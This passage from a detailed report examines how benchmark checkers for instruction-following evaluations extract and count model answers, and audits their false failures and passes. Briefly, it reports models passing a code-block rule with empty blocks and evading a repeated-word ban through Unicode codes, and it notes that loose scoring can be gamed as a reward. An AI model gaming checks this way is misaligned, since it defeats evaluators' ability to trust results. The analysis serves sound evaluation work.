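Loose scoring is little help with reasoning, which can run to many paragraphs. Many models put their reasoning between two markers, so software can delete everything from one to the other. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, did this before passing answers from Qwen3, a family of open models, to IFEval's official checker. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes* (2025) announce a setting that does the same for a popular collection of tests. Two people can therefore run the same model on the same prompts but check different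 text, if only one of them removes the reasoning.

Deleting the reasoning works only if the model finishes it. The program in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_eval.adapters.interceptors.reasoning_interceptor* removes everything up to the end marker. If the model reaches its output limit before writing that marker, the program removes nothing, and the checker receives the unfinished reasoning as the answer.

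Models sometimes reach the output limit before they finish reasoning. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave five models a limit of 4,096 tokens, the word fragments in which models produce text, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs ended before the reasoning did. The test was multiple-choice, so the rate for constraint-following prompts may differ. NVIDIA's *Remove Reasoning Traces* recommends comparing how many responses started reasoning with how many finished, to check whether the limit was high enough.

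If a program also removed unfinished reasoning, it would leave an empty response, which would satisfy a ban on commas and a requirement to use fewer than 100 words. IFEval's code avoids this by failing every constraint when the response is empty, and Liquid AI does the same.

An end marker doesn't guarantee that only the answer follows it, either. Researchers sometimes insert the marker themselves to cut the reasoning short, but Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn’t Stop Reasoning* that the model may keep reasoning after it.

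Even when the deletion works, the reasoning has already influenced the answer. Senthil Kumar ran five sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off. With it on, prompt-level strict scores fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, and 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Final answers were 11 to 67 words longer on average. For constraints on exact wording and punctuation, the pass rate fell by 8.5 points, but by only about 2 points among answers of similar length. In another model family, Hunyuan, reasoning raised the overall scores of three models and left a fourth unchanged. *When Thinking Fails*, which tested more than 20 models, found that asking them to reason first lowered IFEval accuracy, partly because they added unnecessary content to their answers.

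*ReasonIF* (2025) argues that a model should follow the user's instructions in its reasoning as well as its answer, because this makes the model easier to control and its work easier to inspect. That is reasonable for an instruction about which language to reason in but makes little sense for a word limit on an essay, so a benchmark that checks both the reasoning and the answer should report the results separately.

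### Answer tags and the fallback

In Constraint Saturation Evaluation, the benchmark with up to 12 constraints per prompt, Vasileva requires the model to put its answer between an opening and a closing tag. The checker reads only the text between them, which avoids having to guess which lines are additions. Greetings, notes and reasoning can go outside the tags.

The program needs rules for responses that don't follow this format exactly:

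- If there are several pairs of tags, the last pair counts, because a model may revise its answer. An earlier version took the first tag, which was sometimes part of a quotation from the instructions.
- If there is an opening tag but no closing one, everything after the opening tag counts, so an answer that reached the output limit can still pass some constraints.
- If there are no tags, the whole response counts. This is the *fallback*.

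The program then removes the marks for bold, italics and headings, but keeps bullet points, tables and code blocks, which some constraints require. Notes and Markdown caused about 80% of the checker's errors in an audit of an earlier version, and Vasileva expects tags to eliminate both kinds of error.

Tags can conflict with constraints on the entire response. If a prompt requires only JSON, a model that adds tags breaks the rule as written. The prompt therefore has to specify that the constraints apply only inside the tags.

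Twelve of the 15 models used the tags in at least 90% of their responses. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro (47%), Kimi K2.6 (67%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (73%). One appendix gives 47% as the share of Gemini's responses *without* tags, but the main text and another appendix give it as the share with them. When a response had no tags, the fallback scored the model's reasoning as if it were the answer.

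| Model | Responses with tags | Constraint-level score (rank) | Prompt-level score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | at least 90% | 79.8% (1st) | 64.2% (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 46.4% (6th) | 12.4% (12th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 42.1% (11th) | 39.4% (3rd) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73% | 22.4% (14th) | 22.4% (7th) |

Reasoning text is usually too long and contains drafts, counts and quotations from the prompt, so it tends to fail many constraints at once. On a prompt with ten constraints, a model can fail ten times in the constraint-level score but only once in the prompt-level score. Vasileva says this is why Gemini ranks 11th on one score and third on the other. The fallback can also produce false passes. If the prompt requires the word "solar" and the model repeats that requirement in its reasoning, the checker finds the word even if the answer never uses it.

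Missing tags can't fully explain why DeepSeek's two scores are equal. Even if 27% of its responses had failed every constraint, the other 73% would have included some that met only part of their constraints, which should make the constraint-level score higher than the prompt-level score. But the constraint-level score gives a prompt with 12 constraints 12 times the weight of a prompt with one, while the prompt-level score weights all prompts equally. DeepSeek met 81% of constraints in prompts with one constraint and 12% in prompts with 12, so this weighting lowers its constraint-level score.

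Dividing Gemini's score by the share of its responses with tags would probably overstate its ability, because it seems to have used tags mostly on the easier prompts. If none of its untagged responses passed, it fully satisfied about 84% of the tagged ones, far above GPT-5.5's overall 64%. With one constraint, Gemini scored 90.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter model from Google, scored 78.1%. With 12 constraints, Gemini scored 17.9% and Flash-Lite scored 42.4%. If longer prompts led Gemini to reason for longer and omit the tags, part of its fall is due to missing tags rather than an inability to satisfy 12 constraints.

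The output limit also affects a model's rank. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with a limit of 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384. The published ranking uses the higher limit for that model and the lower one for the other 14. In a separate experiment, Vasileva raised DeepSeek's limit, and its prompt-level score then fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three. DeepSeek's place in the main ranking therefore partly reflects the limit the benchmark imposed.

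### Whether a missing tag is a failure

Vasileva reasonably calls a missing tag an instruction-following failure in its own right, since the prompt asked for tags and software that relied on them would find no answer. But the fallback can turn this one failure into as many as 12 by giving false verdicts on constraints that the answer may have met. Some tags are also missing because the model reached the output limit, which is partly the builder's responsibility.

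Jo and colleagues counted a response as wrong if their program couldn't find an answer in it. The program searched the reasoning as well as the final answer, and in one example a search rule took its answer from the reasoning. The results also depended heavily on which rule the program used. Qwen3-8B ranked above the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B with one search rule, but below both with a more flexible version of the same rule. To address these problems, the researchers showed the model its earlier output and asked it to state its final answer again. This works for a multiple-choice letter but not for an essay with a word limit, because the second essay would be a new text with its own word count.

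It is better for a constraint-following benchmark to treat the tag as a separate constraint and publish how often each model used it. If a response has no tags, the builder can fail the whole prompt in the prompt-level score, since software that relied on the tags would have nothing to use. The individual constraints are better left unscored than judged on the wrong text. Leaving them out biases the constraint-level score if tags are missing mostly on hard prompts, so the builder should report the share of unscored responses beside that score.

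### What the user sees and what the checker reads

None of these methods reads quite the same text as a person using a chat program.

| Part of the output | Person in a chat program | Strict scoring | Loose scoring | Answer tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here it is:" on the first line | sees it | includes it | passes with or without it | exclude it if it is outside |
| Asterisks around a phrase | sees bold type | includes them | passes with or without them | program removes them |
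| Closing note of two paragraphs | sees both | includes both | can drop only the second | exclude both if they are outside |
| Reasoning | usually sees little or none of it | includes it unless software removed it first | includes most of it unless software removed it first | exclude it, unless the tags are missing |

IFEval's loose score combines removing asterisks, which brings the checked text closer to what the person sees, with removing lines, which takes it further away. A rise from the strict score to the loose one may therefore come from harmless bold type or from an overlong response. To avoid this ambiguity, a benchmark builder can ignore formatting marks in every response, except where a constraint concerns them, and leave the lines in place.

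Which part of the output to check depends on how the text will be used. If a company's software publishes or processes the output without anyone reading it, the checker should cover all of it, because an extra greeting would appear on the page or break the JSON. The checker should also cover all of a chat reply that must have fewer than 20 words, except the hidden reasoning. If a person will copy an email out of the reply, only the email matters, and tags are the most reliable way to mark it.

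Tags also suit research on how many constraints a model can satisfy at once, as long as the output limit leaves room for both the reasoning and the answer. The strict score is safer for comparison with published IFEval results. The loose score is a poor training reward because a model could pass with an overlong response by putting the excess in the first or last paragraph.

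## Counting characters, words, sentences and paragraphs

Once a checker has the right part of the output, it has to divide the text into units and count them. Each unit has more than one reasonable definition, as two short sentences are enough to show:

> Dr. Lee's state-of-the-art lab opened at 9 a.m. It cost $3.5 million.

Most readers would count 12 words and two sentences. Programs that follow common rules can count 12, 15 or 18 words, and one, two, three or five sentences.

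### Characters

Software can measure text in *bytes*, the units in which a computer stores it, or in *code points*, the numbered entries in Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all writing systems. It can also count the characters a reader sees, which Unicode calls *grapheme clusters*. The three counts agree for plain English text but not for text with accents or emoji. The byte counts below are for UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web.

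| Text | Bytes | Code points | Visible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| naïve, with ï stored as one code point | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| naïve, with ï stored as i plus an accent mark | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| the Brazilian flag emoji | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Unicode can encode the "ï" in "naïve" as one code point or two. The two versions look identical on screen, but a program that enforces a five-character limit by counting code points will pass the first and fail the second. The text-counting library textmetrics avoids this by counting visible characters.

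One constraint in Constraint Saturation Evaluation requires an exact number of characters. Vasileva states in the prompt that spaces and punctuation count, and the checker measures the text's length with a Python function that counts code points. Whether spaces count is the question that matters most in English, and the example text has 69 characters with them and 58 without. Counting bytes instead of code points can also change the result, because a curly apostrophe in "Lee's" takes three bytes instead of one. A program that counted bytes would get 71 and fail the text on a 70-character limit.

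### Words

The simplest way to count words is to split the text at spaces and line breaks, which gives 12 words for the example. Counting unbroken runs of letters and digits instead gives 18. Unicode's default rules for word boundaries give a number in between, because they keep "Lee's" and "3.5" whole but break at hyphens.

| Part of the example | Split at whitespace | Unicode rules | Runs of letters and digits |
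|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| state-of-the-art | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| a.m. | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $3.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the other eight words | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 15 | 18 |

IFEval's released code counts each run of letters, digits and underscores as a word, so "don't" is two words. Because "get-together" is also two, the reply to the riddle about catching and throwing fails its word limit. IFEval's prompts ask for a number of words without defining what counts as a word.

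This rule usually counts more words than a person would. For example, it counts 110 words in an informal text of 100 words with ten contractions. A maximum word limit is therefore a little harder to meet than it appears, and a minimum is a little easier. IFBench reuses the same function for its word ranges, although some of its other checks split the text at spaces.

Splitting at whitespace leaves punctuation attached to words, which matters most when a constraint concerns a particular word. Vassar College's *Assignment 1*, a programming exercise, has students count words in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Splitting at whitespace gives a count of only 24 for "hatter", because "hatter." and "hatter," count as different words. The exercise gives the correct number as 57, but that includes one "hatters" and one "hatter's", so the count is 55 if plurals and possessives are treated as different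 words.

A dash with a space on either side also becomes a word. *CAPITU*, the Brazilian Portuguese benchmark, removes punctuation before it splits the text. This gets rid of stray dashes and still gives 12 words for the example, including "stateoftheart".

IFEval also uses two definitions of a word in its keyword constraints, and both make the constraints easier for the model to pass. It counts a required word even inside another word, so "education" satisfies a rule to include "cat". But it counts a banned word only when it appears as a whole word, so "education" doesn't break a rule against "cat".

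It is similarly unclear what counts as one number. A reader finds two in the example, 9 and 3.5, but a search for runs of digits finds three because it splits 3.5 into 3 and 5. The code that counts integers in Constraint Saturation Evaluation would also include the "1." and "2." at the start of list items, so Vasileva never combines constraints on how many numbers a text contains with the puzzle that requires a numbered list.

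### Sentences

The crudest rule ends a sentence at every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, regardless of context. Språkbanken's *sbx-mul-sentence-sparv-punctuation* (2021), a tool from a Swedish centre for language data, uses this rule. By that rule the example has five sentences, one of which ends at "$3."

Requiring a space after the punctuation mark keeps "a.m." and "3.5" intact but still gives three sentences, the first of which is "Dr." Unicode's default rules also give three. They don't end a sentence before a lowercase word, but "Lee's" is capitalized, so they still split after "Dr."

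A list of abbreviations prevents a false split after "Dr." but can make a program miss real sentence endings. According to its documentation on MetaCPAN, the rule-based splitter *Lingua::EN::Sentence* doesn't split after common abbreviations or after single letters with dots, as in "U.S.A." If it handles "a.m." in the same way, it will count the whole example as one sentence. The last full stop in "a.m." both completes the abbreviation and ends the sentence, and a list of abbreviations can't identify such cases. The documentation reports a similar failure with "the answer is X.", where the X looks like an initial.

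IFEval's sentence counts come from *Punkt*, a trained splitter in NLTK, the Python library that COLLIE also uses. Punkt treats full stops, question marks and exclamation marks as possible sentence endings and classifies each one using lists learned from a large amount of text. One list holds abbreviations. Another holds pairs such as "S." and "Bach", which are evidence that the full stop between them doesn't end a sentence. Punkt also uses capital letters. Because "it" is normally lowercase in the middle of a sentence, "It" after "a.m." suggests a new one. With this evidence, a trained splitter can count two sentences, as a reader does.

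Punkt still makes mistakes. Davis (2012) tried it on some sample text and reported errors with "e.g.", "i.e." and numbered lists. It also got "Mr. Pain" wrong after handling "Mr. T. Pain" correctly, and it split a quoted sentence from the longer one containing it, leaving the closing quotation mark on its own. The stray quotation mark may now be less of a problem, since NLTK has kept closing punctuation with the preceding sentence since version 3.0. Errors with numbered lists matter more for a benchmark because language models write so many of them. If the splitter treats each "1." or "2." as a sentence, a list of five sentences counts as ten.

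Headings and bullet points can make a program count too few sentences. Punkt treats only three punctuation marks as possible sentence endings, so it joins a heading without punctuation to the sentence below. Five bullet points without full stops count as one sentence. The splitter documented on MetaCPAN also ends a sentence at a blank line, so it counts the same heading as a separate sentence. People would disagree about some of these cases too. If a prompt asks for exactly five sentences and the response is a heading followed by five sentences, there is no single correct verdict.

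The unit tests that Google Research wrote for IFEval's sentence-count checker use four made-up strings, such as "xxxx. xx,x! xxxx. x(x)x?", and confirm that each has four sentences. None of the strings has an abbreviation, a decimal, a quotation or a list.

Published accuracy figures for sentence splitters tend to be in the high nineties (percent) for newspaper text. Read, Dridan and colleagues (2012) surveyed splitters for English in *Sentence Boundary Detection* and found that earlier results were hard to compare or reproduce, and that researchers knew little about how accuracy varied with the type of text. This is a problem for anyone who applies a splitter to chatbot replies full of headings and lists.

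A sentence splitter with high accuracy per boundary can still miscount a fair number of texts. If it gets each boundary right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it will get every boundary right in only about 90% of ten-sentence texts ($0.99^{10}$). The total can still be correct if the splitter misses one boundary and invents another, but a program checking the length of each sentence would then measure the wrong text.

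Some sentence-splitting errors don't affect the count. When Grammarly compared sentence splitters on two collections of text, it deleted punctuation before looking for mistakes, so it accepted a break on either side of a closing quotation mark. That tolerance is reasonable for checking the number of sentences, but would be wrong for checking that every sentence ends with a full stop.

### Paragraphs

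Paragraphs have no punctuation of their own, so a checker has to rely on the layout. It can count a new paragraph at every line break, at every blank line, or only at a specified divider. IFEval uses the last two for different constraint types. For a plain paragraph count, Zhou and colleagues tell the model to separate paragraphs with three asterisks. If one of the paragraphs must also start with a given word, the prompt specifies two line breaks instead.

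Requiring a set divider between paragraphs prevents most disputes about how many there are, but not all. Google Research's tests allow an extra divider before the first paragraph or after the last. If a response ends with two dividers and nothing between them, it fails a two-paragraph constraint, even though a reader would see two paragraphs and some extra asterisks.

A rule based on blank lines is closer to how people write, but it needs more interpretation. Suppose an email has a greeting, two paragraphs and a sign-off, with a blank line between each. The sender would probably say it has two paragraphs, but a program would count four. Headings and the verses of a poem are ambiguous in the same way. A stray space on a blank line can also change the count. Readers can't see it, but a program that searches for two consecutive line breaks will miss the paragraph break.

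### Verdicts that depend on the definition

Each constraint below is one that the example text can pass or fail, depending on the rule.

| Constraint | Passes if the checker | Fails if the checker |
|---|---|---|
| at most 15 words | splits at whitespace (12) or uses Unicode rules (15) | counts runs of letters and digits (18) |
| at least 15 words | uses Unicode rules or counts runs | splits at whitespace |
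| no word longer than ten characters | splits words at hyphens | treats "state-of-the-art" as one word (16 characters) |
| exactly two sentences | recognises "Dr." as an abbreviation and still ends a sentence at "a.m." | ends a sentence after "Dr." |
| at least four words in every sentence | finds two sentences, of eight and four words | treats "Dr." as a sentence of one word |

The last two rows show how one bad split can cause several false failures, since the error affects every constraint that depends on the sentences. Vasileva found little correlation between a response's failures on different constraints (0.067 on average). The main exception was constraints that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences, which can also fail together when the model is at fault.

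A benchmark builder can prevent some of these disputes by putting the definition in the prompt. In Constraint Saturation Evaluation, eight of the 36 constraint types define a word as "any whitespace-separated token". Here a token is a stretch of text without spaces, not one of the fragments a model reads. The exact word count constraint adds two examples, "state-of-the-art" and "don't", each of which counts as one word.

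| Unit | IFEval | Constraint Saturation Evaluation | *CAPITU* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | no constraint on total characters | includes spaces and punctuation; stated in the prompt | includes spaces |
| Word | run of letters, digits and underscores; not stated | text between spaces; stated for eight types | text between spaces, after removing punctuation |
| Sentence | Punkt's decision; not stated | not stated | text between end punctuation marks |
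| Paragraph | text between dividers or double line breaks; stated | not stated | text between double line breaks |

It is fair to fail a response under a definition the model was given, even if that definition differs from ordinary usage. Taken literally, the definition in Constraint Saturation Evaluation counts every bullet point's hyphen as a word, and the vertical bars of a table too, because the program leaves both in the text.

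The definition also has gaps. A constraint on the length of every word doesn't include the definition or say whether attached punctuation counts. With a limit of seven characters, "million" would pass and "million." would fail. The prompts don't define sentences or paragraphs, although these are harder to define than words. Vasileva does avoid one absurd case by never combining sentence constraints with a requirement that the reply be entirely JSON, in which the program would find no sentences.

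A prompt that asks for at least 400 words doesn't need to define a word, because a model can write 500 and pass under any of these rules. An exact count has no such margin, so it is worth adding a definition to the prompt.

### Syllables, languages and kinds of sentence

Checking some constraints requires information that the text doesn't directly contain. One IFBench constraint is to alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. English spelling is a poor guide to syllable counts, so the checker needs another source for them. EvalScope's *IFBench* page, which explains how to run the benchmark, lists the syllable-counting package syllapy among the software to install.

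Syllable counters combine spelling rules with lists of exceptions. Code from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) has separate lists for problematic words and counts one syllable in any word of one or two letters, which is wrong for "Io", the moon of Jupiter. It also removes characters that aren't letters, so it would count no syllables in "9". Even a perfect dictionary couldn't give a single correct count for "every", which has two syllables for some speakers and three for others. When a constraint requires syllable counts to alternate, one wrong count is enough to fail the whole response.

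Another IFBench constraint, which Pyatkin and colleagues chose because it is challenging, requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. The released code classifies a sentence as declarative if its last character is a full stop and as interrogative if it is a question mark. The command "Tell me when the tide turns." therefore counts as declarative. A sentence that ends with a question mark and then a closing quotation mark may count as neither. The ratio has to be exact, so one such sentence can change the result.

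*CAPITU* includes a constraint to use only declarative sentences, but its checker only tests for the absence of question marks and exclamation marks, so a command ending in a period also passes. The check would be accurate if the constraint were to avoid those two marks.

To check which language a response is in, IFEval uses langdetect, a library that compares the letter patterns in a text with those of known languages and returns the most likely one. The constraint requires the entire response to be in one language, but the program is more lenient, which allows for foreign names. In Google Research's tests, "Desayunamos en McDonald's hoy" has to pass as Spanish and "Today we visit the Louvre" as English. But because the program returns one language for the whole text, it can also miss an English sentence in a long Spanish response.

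Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025), in *Got Compute, but No Data*, checked some of langdetect's decisions for a Finnish version of IFEval. Langdetect classified 22 of 510 responses from their model as not Finnish. The researchers read those 22 and found that 19 mixed Finnish with other languages, such as English and German. Langdetect was right to fail these 19 under the constraint's wording, though a user might see a Finnish answer with some English in it. The researchers report reading only the 22, so it is unclear how many of the other 488 also mixed languages.

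Language detection is also an exception to the rule that a program always returns the same verdict on the same text. According to langdetect's documentation, results for short or ambiguous text can vary between runs unless the user fixes the random seed, so a benchmark that uses langdetect should fix the seed.

### Checkers for other languages

Translating an English benchmark's prompts leaves its checkers unchanged. Zosa and colleagues translated IFEval with a commercial service, then dropped 31 of the 541 prompts because these asked for a response in a language other than English and their model handled only English and Finnish. The remaining constraints include rules for all capitals and all lowercase that also tell the model to write in English, so a Finnish version has to change that part of both the wording and the check.

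Word limits mean something different in Finnish. "Talossanikin" is one word and translates as "in my house too", so a 400-word minimum requires more content than in English. Required keywords are harder to check because Finnish words change form. A search for "käsi" (hand) won't find "kädessä" (in the hand). Finnish also adds endings to abbreviations with a colon, as in "EU:n" (of the EU), which IFEval's word counter would count as two words. Scores on a translated benchmark therefore aren't directly comparable with the English ones, even if the same code produces both.

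The researchers behind *CAPITU* wrote their constraints in Portuguese from the start. The benchmark has 59 types, each with its own checker:

| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 17 | each sentence has at most a set number of words |
| Words | 11 | use a minimum number of connectives |
| Pattern | 8 | use a minimum number of words ending in *-inho* or *-inha* |
| Forbidden | 7 | no first-person pronouns |
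| Structure | 6 | the first letters of the sentences spell a word |
| Punctuation | 5 | use a minimum number of semicolons |
| Format | 5 | write everything in capitals |

The word-ending patterns are the most distinctively Portuguese. The ending *-inho* usually marks a diminutive, as in "livrinho" (little book), *-ando* marks a verb form similar to English "-ing", and *-mente* corresponds to "-ly". The checker tests only the ending, so it accepts "vinho" (wine), which isn't a diminutive. By the documented pattern, it wouldn't count "livrinhos" (little books), which is a diminutive but ends in *s*. Both results are correct, because the instruction is about how words end and doesn't mention diminutives. The researchers acknowledge that an invented word with the right ending would pass, but their manual audit found no false passes of this kind.

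Grammatical categories are harder to check. To find first-person pronouns in Portuguese, the program uses a list of 16, including "eu" (I) and "meu" (my), but Portuguese speakers often leave the pronoun out. "Li o romance" (I read the novel) contains no word on the list because the verb alone shows the subject. It satisfies a ban on first-person pronouns but not a ban on the first person, so the prompt has to be worded exactly.

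The lists of connectives have the opposite weakness. One prompt asks for at least two connectives and gives "portanto, assim, além disso, etc." as examples. The "etc." implies that others are allowed, but the program accepts only those on its closed list, so a response that uses a less common connective can be wrongly marked as failing. Listing every accepted word in the prompt would prevent this but make the task easier.

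Portuguese also uses full stops to separate thousands, so 3,500 is written "3.500". The documentation for *CAPITU* describes sentence counting as a split at end punctuation and mentions no exception for numbers or abbreviations. If the code has none, a price in the thousands adds one to the sentence count.

Splitting at spaces and counting runs of letters can both undercount words in languages written without spaces. The Chinese sentence "我喜欢喝茶。" ("I like drinking tea") has five characters and a full stop, but both methods count it as one word. According to its documentation, textmetrics gives the same result for unspaced Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. A response of several thousand characters could therefore pass a 100-word limit.

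The usual remedy is a *segmenter*, a program that decides where the words are. The Stanford NLP Group recommends a separate segmenter for Chinese and Arabic because its standard tokenizer isn't meant for them. But one segmenter may treat "喝茶" (drink tea) as one word and another as two, so the total depends on which one the checker's builder uses. A character limit is better for Chinese, and it is also the usual way to specify length in Chinese. Sentence counting needs to be adapted too. Punkt's default list of possible sentence endings includes the English full stop but not the Chinese one, so a checker with that setting would count a whole Chinese essay as one sentence.

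*MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual benchmark, uses rules where possible and a model judge for the rest. This avoids writing every checker for every language, but the results then depend on how well the judge handles each language.

### Telling a model's miscount from the checker's

Some failed length constraints are due to miscounting by the model, not errors in the checker. A model reads and writes in tokens, so "state-of-the-art" may be split into several tokens, while a common seven-letter word may be a single token. The number of letters in a word isn't visible in the token, so the model has to have learned it. There is also no fixed rule for converting a number of tokens to a number of words.

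The model also has to keep a running total, but it writes one token at a time and has no built-in counter, as *CAPITU* notes in its error analysis. To finish on exactly 100 words, it must plan an ending that fits the number of words left. A limit of "at most 100" is much easier because the model can stop early.

The results in *CAPITU* fit this explanation. On average, models met an exact word count 21.1% of the time and a word-count range 76.2% of the time. The first figure is probably based on very few prompts. It equals 4/19, and several others in the same list are also multiples of 1/19, as they would be if 19 models had each answered one prompt. However, the paper names 18 models, so the details are unclear.

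Some models can meet exact counts, though. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning met every constraint in the Count category of *CAPITU*, and GPT-5 met 99.2%. This is probably because a model that reasons first can draft its text, number the words and correct the draft before it answers.

A pass doesn't always show that the model counted. Constraint Saturation Evaluation has a rule that the number of words must be divisible by a given number. If that number is five, a model that ignores the rule will still satisfy it about one time in five. Vasileva reports a pass rate of 18.3% on this constraint in prompts with at least eight constraints, and the rate hardly falls as the number of constraints grows, which is the pattern luck would produce.

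A benchmark builder can count a response by several definitions to find out whether the model or the checker miscounted. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly 12 words, the model returns the text about Dr. Lee's lab, and a checker like IFEval's counts 18. Splitting at whitespace gives 12, and the six extra words all come from the apostrophe, the hyphens and the full stops inside "a.m." and "3.5". The model almost certainly counted correctly by the everyday definition. If the prompt had asked for 20 words, none of the definitions would give that total, and the error would be the model's.

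The size of an error also helps identify its cause. Vasileva records a score for near misses alongside each verdict, so a 48-word response with a target of 50 scores about 0.96 but still fails. A near miss could come from the model or from the checker's definition of a word. If a response is two words over and contains two contractions, the definition is the first thing to check. If it is 30 words over and has no hyphens, apostrophes or symbols, the model wrote too much.

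## Measuring how often the checker is wrong

Counting one response by several definitions can show whether the model or the checker miscounted. To learn how often a checker is wrong, someone has to judge many of its verdicts independently. Vasileva did this twice for Constraint Saturation Evaluation and listed the faults from both rounds.

### Disputed failures

The first audit covered an earlier version of the benchmark with 30 constraint types. Of the 55,962 failures the checkers reported, Vasileva disputed 5,733, or 10.2%, and sorted them into eight classes.

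| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about the constraint | 3,721 | an essay avoids the letter "j", but a closing note says so and contains a "j" |
| Markdown read as text | 892 | a heading, "# History", seems to start with "#" instead of "H" |
| Code blocks | 503 | five sentences and a block of code count as eight sentences, because the code contains full stops |
| Numbered lists | 379 | the "1." before an item counts as a sentence |
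| Puzzles with several solutions | 234 | the clues leave two people's pets open, but the checker accepts only one arrangement |
| Ordered lists without digits | 126 | the model writes "one. Mouse, two. Rabbit" because another rule bans digits |
| Other list and code formats | 124 | bullet points start with asterisks instead of hyphens |
| Wording inside JSON | 92 | the model copies "is above" from the prompt, but the checker expects "above" |

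The classes add up to 6,071, which is 338 more than the total, so some failures probably belong to more than one class.

Notes about the constraint lower scores most for models that otherwise follow it. They caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the rule against using a given letter, so a low score on that rule mostly reflected the model's tendency to explain its answers.

Some of the disputed cases could be counted either way. In the 124 cases with other formats, the prompt had specified the format, and Vasileva concedes that these may be genuine failures. Markdown is also debatable. One prompt in *CAPITU* requires the response to begin with the word "Observando" (observing). Claude Haiku 4.5 began with a heading whose first word was "Observando", and the program failed it because the first character was "#". *CAPITU* treats this as the model's error and reports the same pattern on 13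 prompts, but Vasileva's audit would have counted it as the checker's error. Auditors therefore need a written rule for such cases before they start counting.

The puzzle fault came from the prompts as much as from the code, because 106 of 189 logic puzzles had more than one solution. The final checker accepts any solution that fits the clues. The final benchmark also never combines an ordered list with a ban on digits. Some constraint labels changed between versions, so readers can't use them to match the audit to the final table. For example, "F3" means bullet lists in the audit but code blocks in the final table.

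Rewritten checkers agreed with the originals on 99.98% of 25,000 verdicts that the audit had not disputed. This suggests that the code contained few errors beyond the eight classes, but it isn't an estimate of the checkers' overall accuracy, because it excludes the disputed verdicts. A model judge also agreed with all 300 verdicts it reviewed.

### Faults in the repaired version

The final version has 36 constraint types, and its 15 models produced 223,643 failures at the time of the second audit. Vasileva had Claude Opus 4.6 re-examine a small sample, with 10 to 20 failures from each of nine groups of constraints. All were near misses, with a partial score of at least 0.80. People then checked each verdict that the model disputed. The audit found four faults:

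- The program read the text after the first answer tag, even when that tag was part of a quotation. This affected at least 7,581 constraint results.
- The sentence splitter treated JSON, tables and bullet lists as prose. Among near misses on rules about the order or length of sentences, 33% to 59% of the failures were false.
- For logic puzzles, the program read everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace. If a response contained two JSON objects, it tried to read both as one. This caused 1,051 false failures, 19.2% of all failures on that constraint.
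- For ordering puzzles, the program could not read some list layouts, such as several items on one line. About 27% of the sampled failures were false.

Repairing the logic-puzzle parser would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on that constraint from 15% to 59%. A fault this large can reverse a comparison between models, because only some models have the habit that triggers it.

The answer tags were added to fix a problem with notes and Markdown, which had caused 4,613 disputed failures, but the code that read the tags then affected even more results. Although the final dataset is several times larger and the affected results were not necessarily all wrong, this shows why a fix needs its own tests.

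Vasileva fixed the first three faults and rescored the responses before the final analysis, but the list-reading fault remains. Models pass the ordering puzzle 36% of the time. If 27% of all its failures were false, the true pass rate would be about 53%. This is only an illustration, because the 27% comes from near misses and may not hold for other failures. The repair for sentences may also be incomplete, since it went into six checkers but not the one that counts the sentences in a response.

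### False passes

Both audits examined only failures, so they could not find false passes. After the first audit, Vasileva called the checkers for ten constraint types "fully reliable", including, with some hesitation, the one for code blocks. A separate review of passing responses found that 82.4% of the passes on the final version's code-block constraint came from empty blocks, which had opening and closing markers but no code between them. The figure was 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

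According to the benchmark's specification, the checker requires non-empty code blocks. By that standard, the responses that passed with empty blocks are false passes, though they arguably satisfy the prompt, which specifies only an exact number of blocks. Without them, the pass rate on the constraint would fall from 67% to about 12%. In the same review, Vasileva found ten responses that got around a ban on repeated words by writing some characters as Unicode codes.

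Impossible prompts offer a partial test for false passes. If two rules can't both hold and a response passes on both, at least one of those passes is false. No model fully passed any of the benchmark's 444 impossible prompts, and Vasileva concludes that the checkers are "airtight". That conclusion is too strong, because one correct fail is enough to fail a prompt, even if all the other verdicts are false passes. At least one of the supposedly impossible pairs is actually possible. It requires sentences that keep getting longer or shorter and alternate between short and long. A response with only two sentences can do both, and the review of passing responses found six cases of this.

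Faults that cause false failures are easier to notice, because people look at the response when a failure surprises them but are unlikely to investigate a plausible pass. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own checks. Of these, 24 caused false failures and two caused false passes. The researchers had first blamed the model for all but one of the 28. These figures count defects, so they don't show how many verdicts were wrong.

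In other domains, whether a program tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it checks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checks used in training. When programs that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. Tests of computer code tend to accept faulty programs instead, because a program can pass if no test covers its fault.

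Checkers for constraints on text can pass a response that breaks the constraint or fail one that meets it. For example, one IFBench constraint requires three sentences with the same number of characters but all different words. In at least one published copy of the code, the checker compares only the character counts, so a response that repeats one sentence three times would pass.

### When the checker changes

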